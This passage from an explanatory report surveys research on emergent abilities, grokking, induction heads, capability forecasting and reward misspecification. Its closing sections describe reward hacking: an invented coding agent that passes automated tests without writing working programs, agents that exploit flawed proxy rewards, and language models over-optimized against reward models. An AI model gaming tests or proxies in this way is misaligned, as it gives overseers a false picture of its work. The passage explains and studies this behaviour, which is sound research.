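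"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" produced jumps in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported them before. The researchers trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and found that the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. A jump appeared when they instead counted the images whose error was below a fixed cutoff. They got similar jumps from networks that classify handwritten characters and digits by giving credit only when a network classified several in a row correctly.

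The GPT-3 experiment is the most direct evidence because it changed only the scoring or the number of questions, but it covers just two arithmetic tasks. The image experiments show that scoring can create a jump, but not that it created any particular jump in a language model. The 92 per cent figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many tasks use each scoring method, because a method used on most tasks would also produce most of the jumps.

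Some jumps may also be due to chance, because researchers can search so many combinations of task, scoring method and model family. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, which with about 40 scoring methods and 10 model families makes some 88,000 combinations. Schaeffer and colleagues claim that some reported emergent abilities appear to be products of the analysis, but they don't claim that language models can't have such abilities.

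Wei and colleagues had already considered part of this explanation. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that small models were assigning higher probabilities to the correct answers while their scores were still close to chance. They still thought the lack of partial credit was at best an incomplete explanation, because jumps also appeared on classification tasks, where an answer isn't a long string of tokens. The Brier-score results partly answer this objection. But Wei and colleagues also pointed out that the smooth loss did not let them predict when a score would start to rise.

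### Thresholds in training loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared models by pre-training loss instead of size. They trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested them on 12 sets of questions. Models with the same loss performed about equally well, whether they had reached it through more parameters or more training text. This helps explain why a smaller model sometimes has an ability that a larger one lacks. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, for example, PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance while GPT-3 with 175 billion did not.

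On eight of the 12 tests, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, they stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then rose. These four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, and the English and Chinese versions of a set of math word problems.

Du and colleagues therefore redefined an emergent ability as one that is absent in models with higher pre-training loss and present in models with lower loss. If the threshold is η and the loss follows L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α for a fixed amount of training text, where L∞ is the loss that no increase in size can remove and N₀ and α are positive constants, the ability appears at

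N = N₀ · (η − L∞)^(−1/α).

To test whether the scoring caused the threshold, Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval by the probability each model gave to the right option, and the threshold remained. The Brier score is harder to interpret because it was already improving before the threshold. A model that gives each of four options a probability of 25 per cent scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75, and models above the threshold loss did no better than this. Du and colleagues conclude that the early improvement was not progress on the task. The models may just have become less confident in wrong answers.

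This is good evidence that some thresholds don't come from all-or-nothing scoring, although the researchers checked only the two multiple-choice exams this way. It is weaker evidence for abrupt jumps, because scores climbed gradually once the loss fell below the threshold. The 2.2 threshold also depends on the training text and how the developers split it into tokens, so it does not carry over to other models. The threshold on MMLU may exist partly because a model has to learn the multiple-choice format before it can show its knowledge. That can't explain the threshold on the word problems, which aren't multiple-choice.

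### Differences between training runs

Most graphs of emergence show one training run at each model size. A number called the seed determines each run's random initial weights and the random order of its data. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) repeated training with many different seeds and found that on some tasks the runs divided into two groups, one that had learned the skill and one that had not, with few in between.

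In one experiment, researchers trained small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 random seeds at each network size. The most common result jumped from failure to success at a certain size, but the share of runs that succeeded, defined as an accuracy above 20 per cent, mostly rose gradually. If the chance of learning a skill is 10 per cent at one model size and 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent at the next four, a researcher who trains one model at each size may well see a sudden jump, or even a skill that appears and then disappears in the next larger model. The average over many runs would rise in a straight line.

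Zhao and colleagues also measured the largest loss on any single token of each answer, which changes continuously as a model improves. The runs still formed two groups, so exact-match scoring did not create the split. This contradicts the idea that a suitable metric will always turn a jump into a smooth curve. Some addition networks also succeeded with only three layers, well below the size at which most succeeded, which counts against assuming that the size at which an ability first appears is the smallest that can support it.

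Training a large language model 80 times would cost far too much, so the researchers approximated it. They took Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, reset the weights of the final attention layer and the output layer to random values, and trained the models further on news text mixed with MMLU questions, repeating this 80 times for each mixture. When MMLU questions made up 5 per cent of the data, most of the 500-million-parameter models scored near zero. At 10 per cent, they split into one group near zero and another at or above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Above 20 per cent, all of them scored roughly 25 per cent. The 1.5-billion-parameter models already did so consistently when MMLU questions made up 10 per cent of the data.

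The groups therefore differed mostly in their ability to give a valid multiple-choice answer, rather than in their knowledge of the subjects. In a third experiment, networks learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted both the correct rule of English grammar and a simpler rule based on word order. Most networks with six layers applied the correct rule to nearly all new sentences, but some applied the simpler rule just as consistently.

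All these experiments used small or partly retrained networks, and no one has measured how much the skills of the largest models vary between complete training runs. If they vary in the same way, a developer who trains a large model once sees only one of the possible outcomes. Another run with the same settings could produce a model that has almost the same loss but also has a skill the first one lacked.

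### Grokking

Abilities can also appear suddenly during the training of a single model. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small networks on arithmetic tables with some entries removed. One task was division modulo 97, in which numbers wrap around after 96, as hours do on a clock. The network answered the training questions almost perfectly in under 1,000 steps, but showed very little ability on the missing entries until about 100,000 steps and took nearly a million to master them. Power and colleagues called this delayed and often sudden generalization "grokking".

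In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what happens inside such a network. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to add numbers modulo 113, using 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. From the finished weights, they established that it had learned to treat numbers as rotations of a circle.

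It turns each number a into a rotation by the angle w·a, where w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k, called a frequency. Rotating by w·a and then by w·b is the same as rotating by w(a + b). For every possible answer c, the network then calculates

cos(w(a + b − c)),

which has its maximum value of 1 when c is the correct sum. A single frequency would barely distinguish the right answer, since one of the wrong ones gives 0.998. The network adds up the results for five frequencies, and these reinforce one another only at the right answer. When Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies, performance fell to chance. Removing all the others slightly improved it.

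Once they knew the method, they could look for it in earlier checkpoints. One of their measures, the restricted loss, is the network's loss when only the five frequencies are kept in its output. Another, the excluded loss, is its loss on the training questions when those frequencies are removed. Removing them should make performance much worse if the network relies on rotations, but should make little difference if it has merely memorized the answers.

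These measures divided training into three phases. For the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network memorized answers. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, it built the rotation method, while its loss on new questions hardly changed. Over roughly the next 4,600 passes, it discarded the memorized answers, and it suddenly became good at new questions only during this cleanup. Weight decay, a standard part of training that continually shrinks the weights, seems to drive the process, because the rotation method works with smaller weights than memorization does. Without weight decay or something similar, the networks didn't grok the task.

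A sudden improvement on a test can follow a long period of gradual change inside a network, and a checkpoint that fails the test may already contain most of the mechanism needed to pass. But Nanda and colleagues needed the finished network to know which frequencies to look for, and they write that they have no general way to predict when the jump will come. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, notes that researchers typically derive measures of this gradual progress from the completed mechanism, then apply them to earlier checkpoints. Researchers have done this most completely in the controlled setting of grokking.

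Grokking also depends on the training conditions. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced it on tasks involving images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic tasks. With enough training data, the networks that Nanda and colleagues studied showed no long delay between learning the training questions and solving new ones, though the losses on both still fell sharply at some point. Language models usually have too much training text to memorize it all. Du and colleagues conjecture that these models might still grok particular patterns, such as addition, while the rest of the text remains only partly learned, but their experiments did not test this.

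### Induction heads

A sudden change also occurs early in the training of real language models. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studied in-context learning, a model's ability to make better predictions as it reads more of a text, without any change to its weights. This ability lets a user teach a model a task by giving examples in the prompt. The paper measured it by comparing the loss on the 500th token of a text with the loss on the 50th.

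The researchers link the change to a mechanism called an induction head. Attention heads are components of a transformer that carry information from one position in a text to another, and an induction head is the second of two that work together. Suppose a story introduces a character called Marta Quell and later mentions "Marta" again. At "Quell", the first head records that the previous word was "Marta". At the second "Marta", the induction head looks for a position with that record, finds "Quell", and makes it more likely as the next word. The method doesn't depend on the particular words, so it works even on repeated sequences of random tokens.

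Olsson and colleagues examined 34 transformers during training. In every language model with more than one layer, induction heads formed during a short period early in training, and the model acquired most of its in-context learning at the same time. When the researchers changed the network's design so that induction heads formed at a different point, in-context learning improved at that point instead. Disabling the heads in small models removed much of their in-context learning. For large models, the evidence is mostly correlational, and other mechanisms that form at the same time could cause part of the improvement.

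The transition appears as a bump in the training loss, so it can't be a product of exact-match scoring. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) studied a similar transition in a small network that had to copy the correct label from examples in its input. At first, the network output one of the two labels in its input at random. Then its accuracy rose abruptly to 99.99 per cent as the induction heads formed.

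Researchers can partly predict when an ability will emerge in very simple cases. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, analysed a minimal version of the task in a modified transformer. They found that the time until an induction head emerges grows with the square of the input length, so doubling the length would make it take about four times as long. They could derive this because they knew the mechanism in advance and had reduced its formation to changes in three quantities. No comparable analysis exists for skills such as writing an exploit.

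Grokking and the formation of induction heads happen over the course of training, while the dispute between Wei and Schaeffer concerns models of different sizes. The two could be connected if larger models go through a transition earlier. Among models trained for the same number of steps, only the larger ones would then have the skill. The average loss could still fall smoothly across sizes, as it does in the quantization model.

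### Smooth progress and complete tasks

Even where Schaeffer and colleagues are right about the scoring, the jump can matter in practice. A program with one wrong line may not run, and a person who makes five mistakes in a 50-step procedure will usually fail. For tasks like these, an exact-match score describes fairly accurately what the model can accomplish. If per-step accuracy rises gradually from 0.90 to 0.99, the model goes from almost never completing all 50 steps correctly to doing so more than half the time.

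Claude Mythos Preview's lead over earlier models was modest on cyber tests that gave partial credit and very large on tests that required a complete attack. Some steps of an attack are much harder than others, so p^L, which assumes that each of L steps has the same probability p of success, is only a rough guide to the chance of completing one.

The formula also leaves out error correction. Suppose a model succeeds at each step 90 per cent of the time, but can tell when it has failed and try once more. If the second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, the model's success rate per step rises to 99 per cent, and its chance of finishing 50 steps rises from 0.5 per cent to 60 per cent. A modest improvement in noticing errors could therefore have the same effect as a large improvement in the underlying skill.

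Whether a low success rate is reassuring depends on how many attempts a user can make. An attacker who can repeat a 50-step task 200 times at no risk, with a 0.5 per cent chance of success each time, has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. In that attacker's hands, the model becomes dangerous earlier than the graph of its accuracy suggests. It becomes dangerous later in the hands of someone who gets only one attempt or would be exposed by a single failure.

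A smooth curve found afterwards is also different from a forecast. Schaeffer and colleagues drew theirs from existing models' answers on tasks that others had already identified as emergent. To forecast an ability this way, someone would have to choose the task beforehand, measure p, the success rate on each step, in smaller models and extrapolate it to a larger one. Small errors in p become large errors in the predicted success rate on a long task. If a forecaster expects p to reach 0.97, the formula predicts a 22 per cent success rate on a 50-step task. If p turns out to be 0.99, the true rate is 60 per cent.

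## How well new capabilities can be forecast

Developers routinely forecast a model's loss before they train it, but forecasting whether the model can do a particular task is much harder. Several methods have worked on tasks that researchers already knew about, mostly with small models or over short ranges, but performance on many tasks follows no simple law.

### Forecasting the loss

Arora and Goyal's formula for the Chinchilla models is one case of the most widely used scaling law:

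L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the unavoidable loss, and the other two terms are the extra loss from a limited number of parameters N and a limited number of training tokens D. Developers train a range of smaller models and choose the values of E, A, B, α and β that best fit those models' losses.

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so compute is C ≈ 6ND. With a fixed budget, a larger network therefore has to train on less text. The best division is the one at which moving a little compute from one to the other no longer helps, which happens when α·A/N^α = β·B/D^β. If developers keep to this division as their budgets grow,

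L − E ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β)).

Fitting α and β to DeepMind's Chinchilla models gives 0.34 and 0.28, so the reducible loss scales with compute to the power of about −0.15. Ten times as much compute therefore removes about 30 per cent of the reducible loss. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute.

Such forecasts need careful experiments. Other researchers had found scaling laws unreliable for models with fewer than about 100 million parameters, but in *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) attribute this to poorly tuned hyperparameters, the settings developers choose before each training run, such as how much to change the weights at each step. They fitted a law to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on models with up to 268 million. They found no usable law when they tried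 only 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, a rough one with 64, and an accurate one with 256. Small models need this much searching because good settings are rarer for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 per cent of combinations came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1 per cent at 134 million.

The law then held for models roughly ten times larger than those used to fit it, but small errors grew at larger scales. Lourie and colleagues fitted the law to several independent samples of training runs and got curves that agreed near the data but implied very different values of E, which matters most at large scale. They also compared two transformer designs. When they estimated E separately for each design, the first was predicted to overtake the second eventually, but when they assumed that both had the same E, the second was predicted to stay ahead.

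### From loss to test scores

An accurate forecast of a model's loss isn't enough to predict its score on a test. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) looked for the stage at which predictability disappears in the calculation that turns a model's probabilities into an accuracy. They tested five families of open models on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks and measured, at every stage, how closely the models' scores on each question rose with training compute.

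The calculation begins with the log-likelihood of the right answer, log p(right), where p(right) is the probability that the model would produce that answer out of all possible text. The next stage considers only the options listed in the question:

share(right) = p(right) / Σ p(option),

where the sum runs over all the options. The model gets one point if the right answer has the largest share and none otherwise.

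On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, log-likelihood scores had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90 per cent of questions. Dividing the probability among the listed options reduced this to about 40 per cent of questions. Converting those probabilities into right or wrong answers weakened the correlations further.

Scores on multiple-choice questions are less predictable because they also depend on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong answers. Suppose that a small model gives the right answer a probability of 0.02, one wrong answer 0.01 and the other wrong answers 0.01 in total. The right answer has half of the combined probability, so the model answers correctly. A larger model gives the right answer 0.04, the first wrong answer 0.05 and the others still 0.01 in total. The right answer's probability has doubled, as a scaling law might predict, but its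 share has fallen to 40 per cent and the model gets the question wrong.

Schaeffer and colleagues found that larger models usually gave more probability to right and wrong options alike. But even when the right option had the same probability, the probability on the wrong options varied by many orders of magnitude. These variations don't average out across a benchmark, because the score on each question depends on which option has the highest probability on that question. A forecaster would have to predict the probability of every wrong option on every question. The researchers saw some signs that this might be possible but did not attempt it.

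The Brier score had removed some of the apparent jumps in Google's LaMDA models, but it also depends on the wrong options, and in this analysis it correlated with compute about as weakly as the shares did. So a score can change smoothly and still be hard to forecast. The analysis covers only multiple-choice tests and models with up to 13 billion parameters. Tests in which the model writes its own answer have no listed wrong options, so they avoid this particular problem.

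### How often test scores follow a law

Some researchers skip these stages and fit test scores directly to the loss. One common formula is

y = a·e^(cx) + b,

where y is the score on a task, x is the model's loss on a chosen sample of text, and a, b and c are fitted constants. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked how often such a formula works, using published results on 46 tasks. It fitted 18 of them well, or 39 per cent. On the other 28, the scores got worse as the loss improved, changed direction, were very noisy, showed no trend, or stayed low and then rose steeply. The steep rises, usually called emergence, are hard to extrapolate because results from the flat part of the curve say little about where it will turn upwards.

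The choice of text for measuring the loss also affected which models looked better. Lourie and colleagues used a conversational question-answering test to compare models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama. When they measured the loss on C4, the RedPajama models reached better scores sooner. When they measured it on computer code, the C4 models did.

The 39 per cent figure comes from one set of models and tests, and better methods might raise it. A second study included ten of the same tasks and found a different trend in three of them. Scores on a test of common-sense questions rose and fell in the first study but followed a regular trend in the second. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, appeared to have no trend in the second study only because the models' losses were too close together. Some apparent failures may therefore come from too little data, but a forecaster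 with the same data could not tell.

Changing the mixture of training data can also make a forecast wrong. In *Capability Salience Vector*, Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025) trained two series of models on the same sources in different proportions. Models from the two series trained with equal compute got different scores on some benchmarks. Open models with equal loss also got different scores. Du and colleagues had found that models with equal loss performed about equally, but they had trained all their models on the same mixture.

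Ge and colleagues give each token its own weight when they calculate the loss, so tokens that reveal a particular skill count for more. To learn the weights for a task, they use existing models' losses on 550 examples and those models' scores on the task. On six benchmarks, the mean squared error of the predicted scores was around 0.001, or a typical error of about three percentage points. The method works only for tasks on which other models already have scores.

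### Forecasting from published models

Most researchers can't afford to train a family of models for each forecast. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) uses existing models instead. It analyses the results of 77 base models from 21 families on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. Three underlying numbers per model account for about 97 per cent of the variation in these results, and the first alone accounts for nearly 80 per cent. The first is roughly a model's general ability, while the second and third emphasize reasoning and programming.

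Let S be the list of these numbers for one model. The method rests on two relationships:

S ≈ θ·log C + ν

score ≈ σ(w·S + v), with σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

In the first equation, a model's abilities rise steadily with the logarithm of its training compute. The constants θ and ν differ between families because some developers get more ability from the same compute. The second equation converts the abilities into a score on a harder task, using weights w and a constant v that all families share. The function σ is an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid, which is another reason steady improvement can look like a jump. If w·S + v rises from −4 to −2, 0 and 2, the score rises from 2 per cent to 12, 50 and 88 per cent.

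Ruan and colleagues report that several supposedly emergent abilities followed such curves, and that they could predict these abilities using only models weaker than the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2. They also predicted GPT-4's performance on tests of multi-step computer tasks from models weaker than GPT-3.5. Because they had many models at closely spaced levels of ability, they could see the start of a rise that might not show up in a family of three to five models. They registered their formulas in advance and committed to reporting how well the formulas predicted later models.

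Forecasting a model that doesn't exist yet requires first predicting its S. This is reasonable for a larger model in a known family, but θ and ν are unknown for a new family. The 97 per cent figure also applies only to the tests the researchers chose, so a skill unrelated to those tests could vary independently.

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimate how high a score developers can reach with good post-training, given the compute spent on pre-training. They used about 5,000 existing results and some 2,000 new ones to fit a sigmoid function of the logarithm of that compute, below which 98 per cent of the models' scores should lie. For example, they estimate that a model pre-trained with 10²⁴ FLOPs can reach 83 per cent on an instruction-following test and 54 per cent on the hardest problems in MATH, a set of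 competition questions.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method by fitting the curve to one period's models and checking it against the next period's. On four of six benchmarks, the share of new models below the curve was within two percentage points of the intended 98 per cent. This result is weaker than it sounds, because a curve set far too high would have every model below it and still miss the target by only two points. Across all six benchmarks, the sigmoid was off by 2.2 points on average, compared with 3.6 for a curve that ignored compute. The test periods were also only a few months long, and the researchers checked the curve only at levels of compute that the earlier models had covered.

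For models with 13 billion parameters, the estimated limit on scores for the hardest MATH problems kept rising, from 3 per cent at the start of the data to 94 per cent at the end. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, it rose from 15 to 52 per cent. Better training methods can evidently matter more than compute, and a forecast based on compute will not account for them.

### Early signs of a skill

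Fine-tuning can make a skill appear in a model that would otherwise be too small to show it. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Charlie Snell and colleagues used this effect to estimate when models without fine-tuning would gain a skill from a few examples in the prompt. They fine-tuned models that still scored at chance on a task, using different amounts of data for that task. With more data, the skill first appeared in weaker models. They fitted a curve to this shift and extended it back to almost no fine-tuning data to get their estimate.

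Snell and colleagues tested the method on four benchmarks, including MMLU and a set of math word problems. In some cases, they could predict whether models trained with up to four times as much compute would have the skill. Developers forecast loss over a much wider range of compute, several orders of magnitude. The method also needs training data for the task, and may be less useful for skills that a little fine-tuning can't bring out.

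Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, look for partial progress without fine-tuning. They give the model a solution written by a human expert or a stronger model and record how well it predicts each token. A model that can't solve a problem may still give high probability to the crucial steps once it has read the earlier ones. They combine ten measures, such as whether the solution's token is among the model's five most likely, with eight ways of weighting the tokens. This gives 80 possible indicators, each a weighted average over the solution.

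Researchers forecast the accuracy of OLMo-3-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, using checkpoints from the first 80,000 steps of its training. They chose an indicator by fitting it to the earlier checkpoints and testing how well it predicted the later ones, then extrapolated to 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as far. The average error over ten benchmarks was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for a forecast based on loss and 5.5 for one based on compute.

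But the new method had the smallest error on only five of the ten benchmarks. On one, it was off by 6.9 points, while the forecast from compute was almost exact. All the accuracy forecasts were for a single model on multiple-choice tests. Patel and colleagues also used their indicators to rank 18 existing models on difficult reasoning tests, with a rank correlation of 0.81, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. Ranking by loss on general text gave 0.36. The indicator ranking is useful for choosing between models, but it doesn't show that the method can predict when a future model will pass a difficult test.

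Researchers can also watch for a skill's internal components during training. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) does this for induction heads, in which a pair of attention heads lets a model continue repeated sequences. The first head, which records the previous token, forms before the model gains this skill. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language, varying only the random seed. The skill appeared between 5,650 and 7,400 steps. The formation time of the first head almost perfectly predicted the order in which the runs gained the skill, with a rank correlation of 0.977, and typically gave 975 steps of warning. A signal based on the loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only about 50 steps of warning.

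Howe also fixed the forecasting rule before applying it to new runs. It gave a correct range of times for all 10 runs with a wider network and for 9 out of 10 with a different language. But later experiments with other training settings showed that the warning time was not a fixed number of steps. The skill tended to appear at about 1.19 times the step number at which the signal appeared, and a revised rule based on this ratio was right for all 5 new runs.

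The most instructive test used training runs in which the skill could not form. In a language where knowing the previous token was useful in itself, the first head appeared anyway, so the original rule gave a false alarm in all 10 runs. Adding a second signal, early improvement in copying repeated sequences, removed the false alarms. The evidence comes from a single-author preprint on one skill in small models, and the method depends on a precursor that researchers had already identified. Howe acknowledges that most capabilities of concern have no known precursor.

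### Forecasting rare behaviour

A developer may also want to know how an existing model will behave after release, when it receives far more requests than it did in testing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) presents a way to predict this from a sample of requests. For each request, the method estimates the elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model responds with a particular behaviour, such as giving instructions for making a dangerous chemical. Most of these probabilities are tiny, so the forecast depends on the largest ones.

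Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood, suggests how the largest probability should grow with the number of requests n. In the form that Jones and colleagues use, −log(−log p_max) rises in a straight line with log n, which is the same as

−log p_max ≈ k·n^(−γ),

where k and γ are positive constants fitted to the upper end of the sample. Suppose the largest probability is 0.01 per cent among 100 requests and 0.1 per cent among 1,000. The formula then predicts about 0.6 per cent among 10,000 and 5 per cent among a million. A test of 1,000 requests with one answer each would probably have found nothing.

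The researchers found that such forecasts worked for up to 1,000 times as many requests as they had tested, for behaviours including help with dangerous chemistry and attempts to gain power. The method depends on later requests resembling the sample, and requests from people deliberately trying to get around a model's safeguards may not. It also applies to one fixed model and does not predict the abilities of the next one.

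### Overall trends and particular skills

Broad measures of progress are smoother than scores on individual tasks. The research institute Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into its Capabilities Index, and the best score on it rose by about 14 points a year between September 2024 and September 2026. As Peters did for cyber skills, the evaluation organization METR measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete in 50% of attempts. This time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025 and has grown faster since 2024.

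An upward trend can also rise beyond what the tests can reliably measure. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had reached that level by May 2026. From then on, METR could tell that a model was above 16 hours but not by how much, so it could no longer check whether the trend was continuing.

A forecaster can extrapolate a smooth aggregate, such as the average loss, and still not know which tasks the next model will master. Zhang and colleagues reduced their benchmark results to three underlying numbers, as Ruan and colleagues had done, and found that only the first rose clearly with compute. General ability may therefore be fairly predictable, while a model's particular strengths depend on its data and training.

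Professional and serious amateur forecasters have often underestimated AI progress. In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of several benchmark scores for June 2022. The forecasters expected the best model to score 12.7 per cent on MATH, and it scored 50.3 per cent. On MMLU, they expected 57.1 per cent and the result was 67.5 per cent. They overestimated how well image classifiers would resist deliberately altered pictures, expecting a score of 70.4 per cent when the result was 66.6 per cent. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, forecasters with strong track records gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave it 8.6 per cent. AI systems reached that score in 2025.

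These are only a few questions, and one surprising result doesn't prove that a low probability was unreasonable. But the largest errors were in mathematics, where the curve Zhang and colleagues fitted also shifted. Forecasts seem to be least accurate in areas where developers are finding better training methods, and new abilities are also most likely to appear in those areas.

Nearly all these methods also require someone to name a capability and build a test for it before it can be forecast. Ruan's method needs weaker models' scores on the task, Snell's needs training data, Patel's needs expert solutions and Howe's needs a known precursor. Jones and colleagues have to decide which behaviour to look for, and someone has to think of the questions that human forecasters answer. Loss curves and general indices avoid this requirement only because they don't predict particular skills.

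## Why alignment training may not cover new abilities

Developers can't reliably forecast which skills a model will gain, so they write rewards and choose training examples for the skills they know about. A reward can only shape actions that a model takes during training. If the model later gains a new ability, its training may not have discouraged it from using that ability. Its behaviour can then get worse even though the reward hasn't changed.

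### New options under an unchanged reward

An invented example shows how this can happen. A developer gives an AI system programming tasks and rewards it whenever its program passes some automated tests. The system can write a program that does the job, which is the route the developer intended, or it can find a way to pass the tests without doing the job. Let a stand for the system's ability, on a scale from 0 to 1, and suppose that

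chance of passing by the intended route = 0.4 + 0.3a

chance of passing by the unintended route = a.

A system that always takes the more promising route will switch when the two chances are equal, at a = 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57.

| Ability | Intended route | Unintended route | Tests passed | Programs that work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 46% | 20% | 46% | 46% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 50% | 55% | 55% |
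| 0.6 | 58% | 60% | 60% | 0% |
| 0.9 | 67% | 90% | 90% | 0% |

Below the switching point, the system does honest work because that earns a higher score. The test results are a proxy reward, a measurable score that stands in for what the developer wants. This proxy was flawed from the start, but the weaker system gained nothing from exploiting the flaw, which is called reward hacking. Once the system passes that point, a developer who watches only the pass rate sees it rise from 55 to 60 per cent and has no reason to worry, even though the share of working programs falls from 55 per cent to zero.

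Checking the work can delay the switch. If reviewers catch a share q of the false passes and withhold the reward, the unintended route succeeds with probability a(1 − q), and the switch moves to a = 0.4/(0.7 − q). Catching 20 per cent of false passes moves the switch to 0.8, and catching 30 per cent moves it to 1, the top of the scale. But a more able system may be harder to catch, so q may fall as a rises.

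The example assumes that the model perfectly maximizes reward, which real models don't do. Training can only reinforce a strategy that the model sometimes tries. A model may also have learned a habit of honest work that persists even where cheating would earn more reward. The arithmetic therefore shows that a gain in ability can be enough to change behaviour, but experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

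### More capable agents and flawed rewards

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents of different abilities on the same flawed rewards. They wrote nine proxy rewards for four simulations: road traffic, a city's response to COVID-19, insulin treatment for diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. They then graded the agents by a separate "true" reward that was not used in training. They measured ability mainly by the size of an agent's network, which they varied by a factor of between a hundred and ten thousand.

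In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled some of the cars joining a highway from a ramp. The true reward was higher for shorter journeys, but the proxy measured average speed. Agents with small networks merged their cars, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp. This raised the average speed because far more cars were already on the highway than on the ramp, but the passengers on the ramp could not complete their journeys.

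The true reward fell as networks grew in five of the nine cases. In four of these, it fell abruptly and the agents switched to a different kind of behaviour, as they did on the ramp. In individual simulations, agents made more capable by longer training, finer control over their actions or better information also earned a lower true reward.

In most cases the proxy and the true reward were positively correlated, so a designer who had checked that they usually rose together would have had little warning of trouble. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad agents by comparing their actions with those of a smaller, trusted agent, but each of their detectors did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one task.

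In the other four cases, larger networks did no harm. One Riverraid proxy rewarded the agent for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game's own score. Larger networks flew better and earned more of both rewards. Some of the five failures depend on the choice of true reward. In the diabetes simulation, larger networks gave the patient safer treatment that used more insulin. This counted as a failure only because Pan and colleagues took the viewpoint of a patient who needed the cheapest treatment. They chose all the rewards themselves, so five out of nine doesn't estimate how often rewards fail in practice.

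### Training too hard on a reward model

The reward for a language model often comes from a reward model, a second network that learns from comparisons which answers people prefer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens as a language model is optimized harder against a reward model. Human grading would have cost too much, so they treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward. They used its rankings to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, as proxies, and then optimized versions of GPT-3 against them.

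They did this in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers, and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. For both methods they measured how far the answers had moved from those of the original model, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL = average of log(p_new / p_old).

The average runs over answers from the optimized model, and p_new and p_old are the probabilities of an answer after and before optimization. With d = √KL, the true reward R followed these curves:

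best-of-n: R = d(α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β·log d).

The constant α reflects the early gains, and β reflects how quickly over-optimization cancels them. Under the first formula, quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, the peak would be at d = 2, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 answers. Under the second formula, for reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), though this formula probably fails very close to d = 0. Beyond the peak, the proxy score keeps rising while the answers get worse.

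Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results with up to 60,000. Larger proxy models and more comparisons gave better results. Two years later, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reported that the reinforcement learning formula also fits newer methods, which train directly on people's preferences without a reward model.

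Random errors in the proxy can't explain the decline. Suppose the proxy score is the true reward plus independent noise, and the reward and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. On average, the true reward would then rise half as much as the proxy score, so it would never fall as the score increased. Optimization must therefore have exploited a systematic error, such as a tendency of the proxy to overrate a certain kind of answer.

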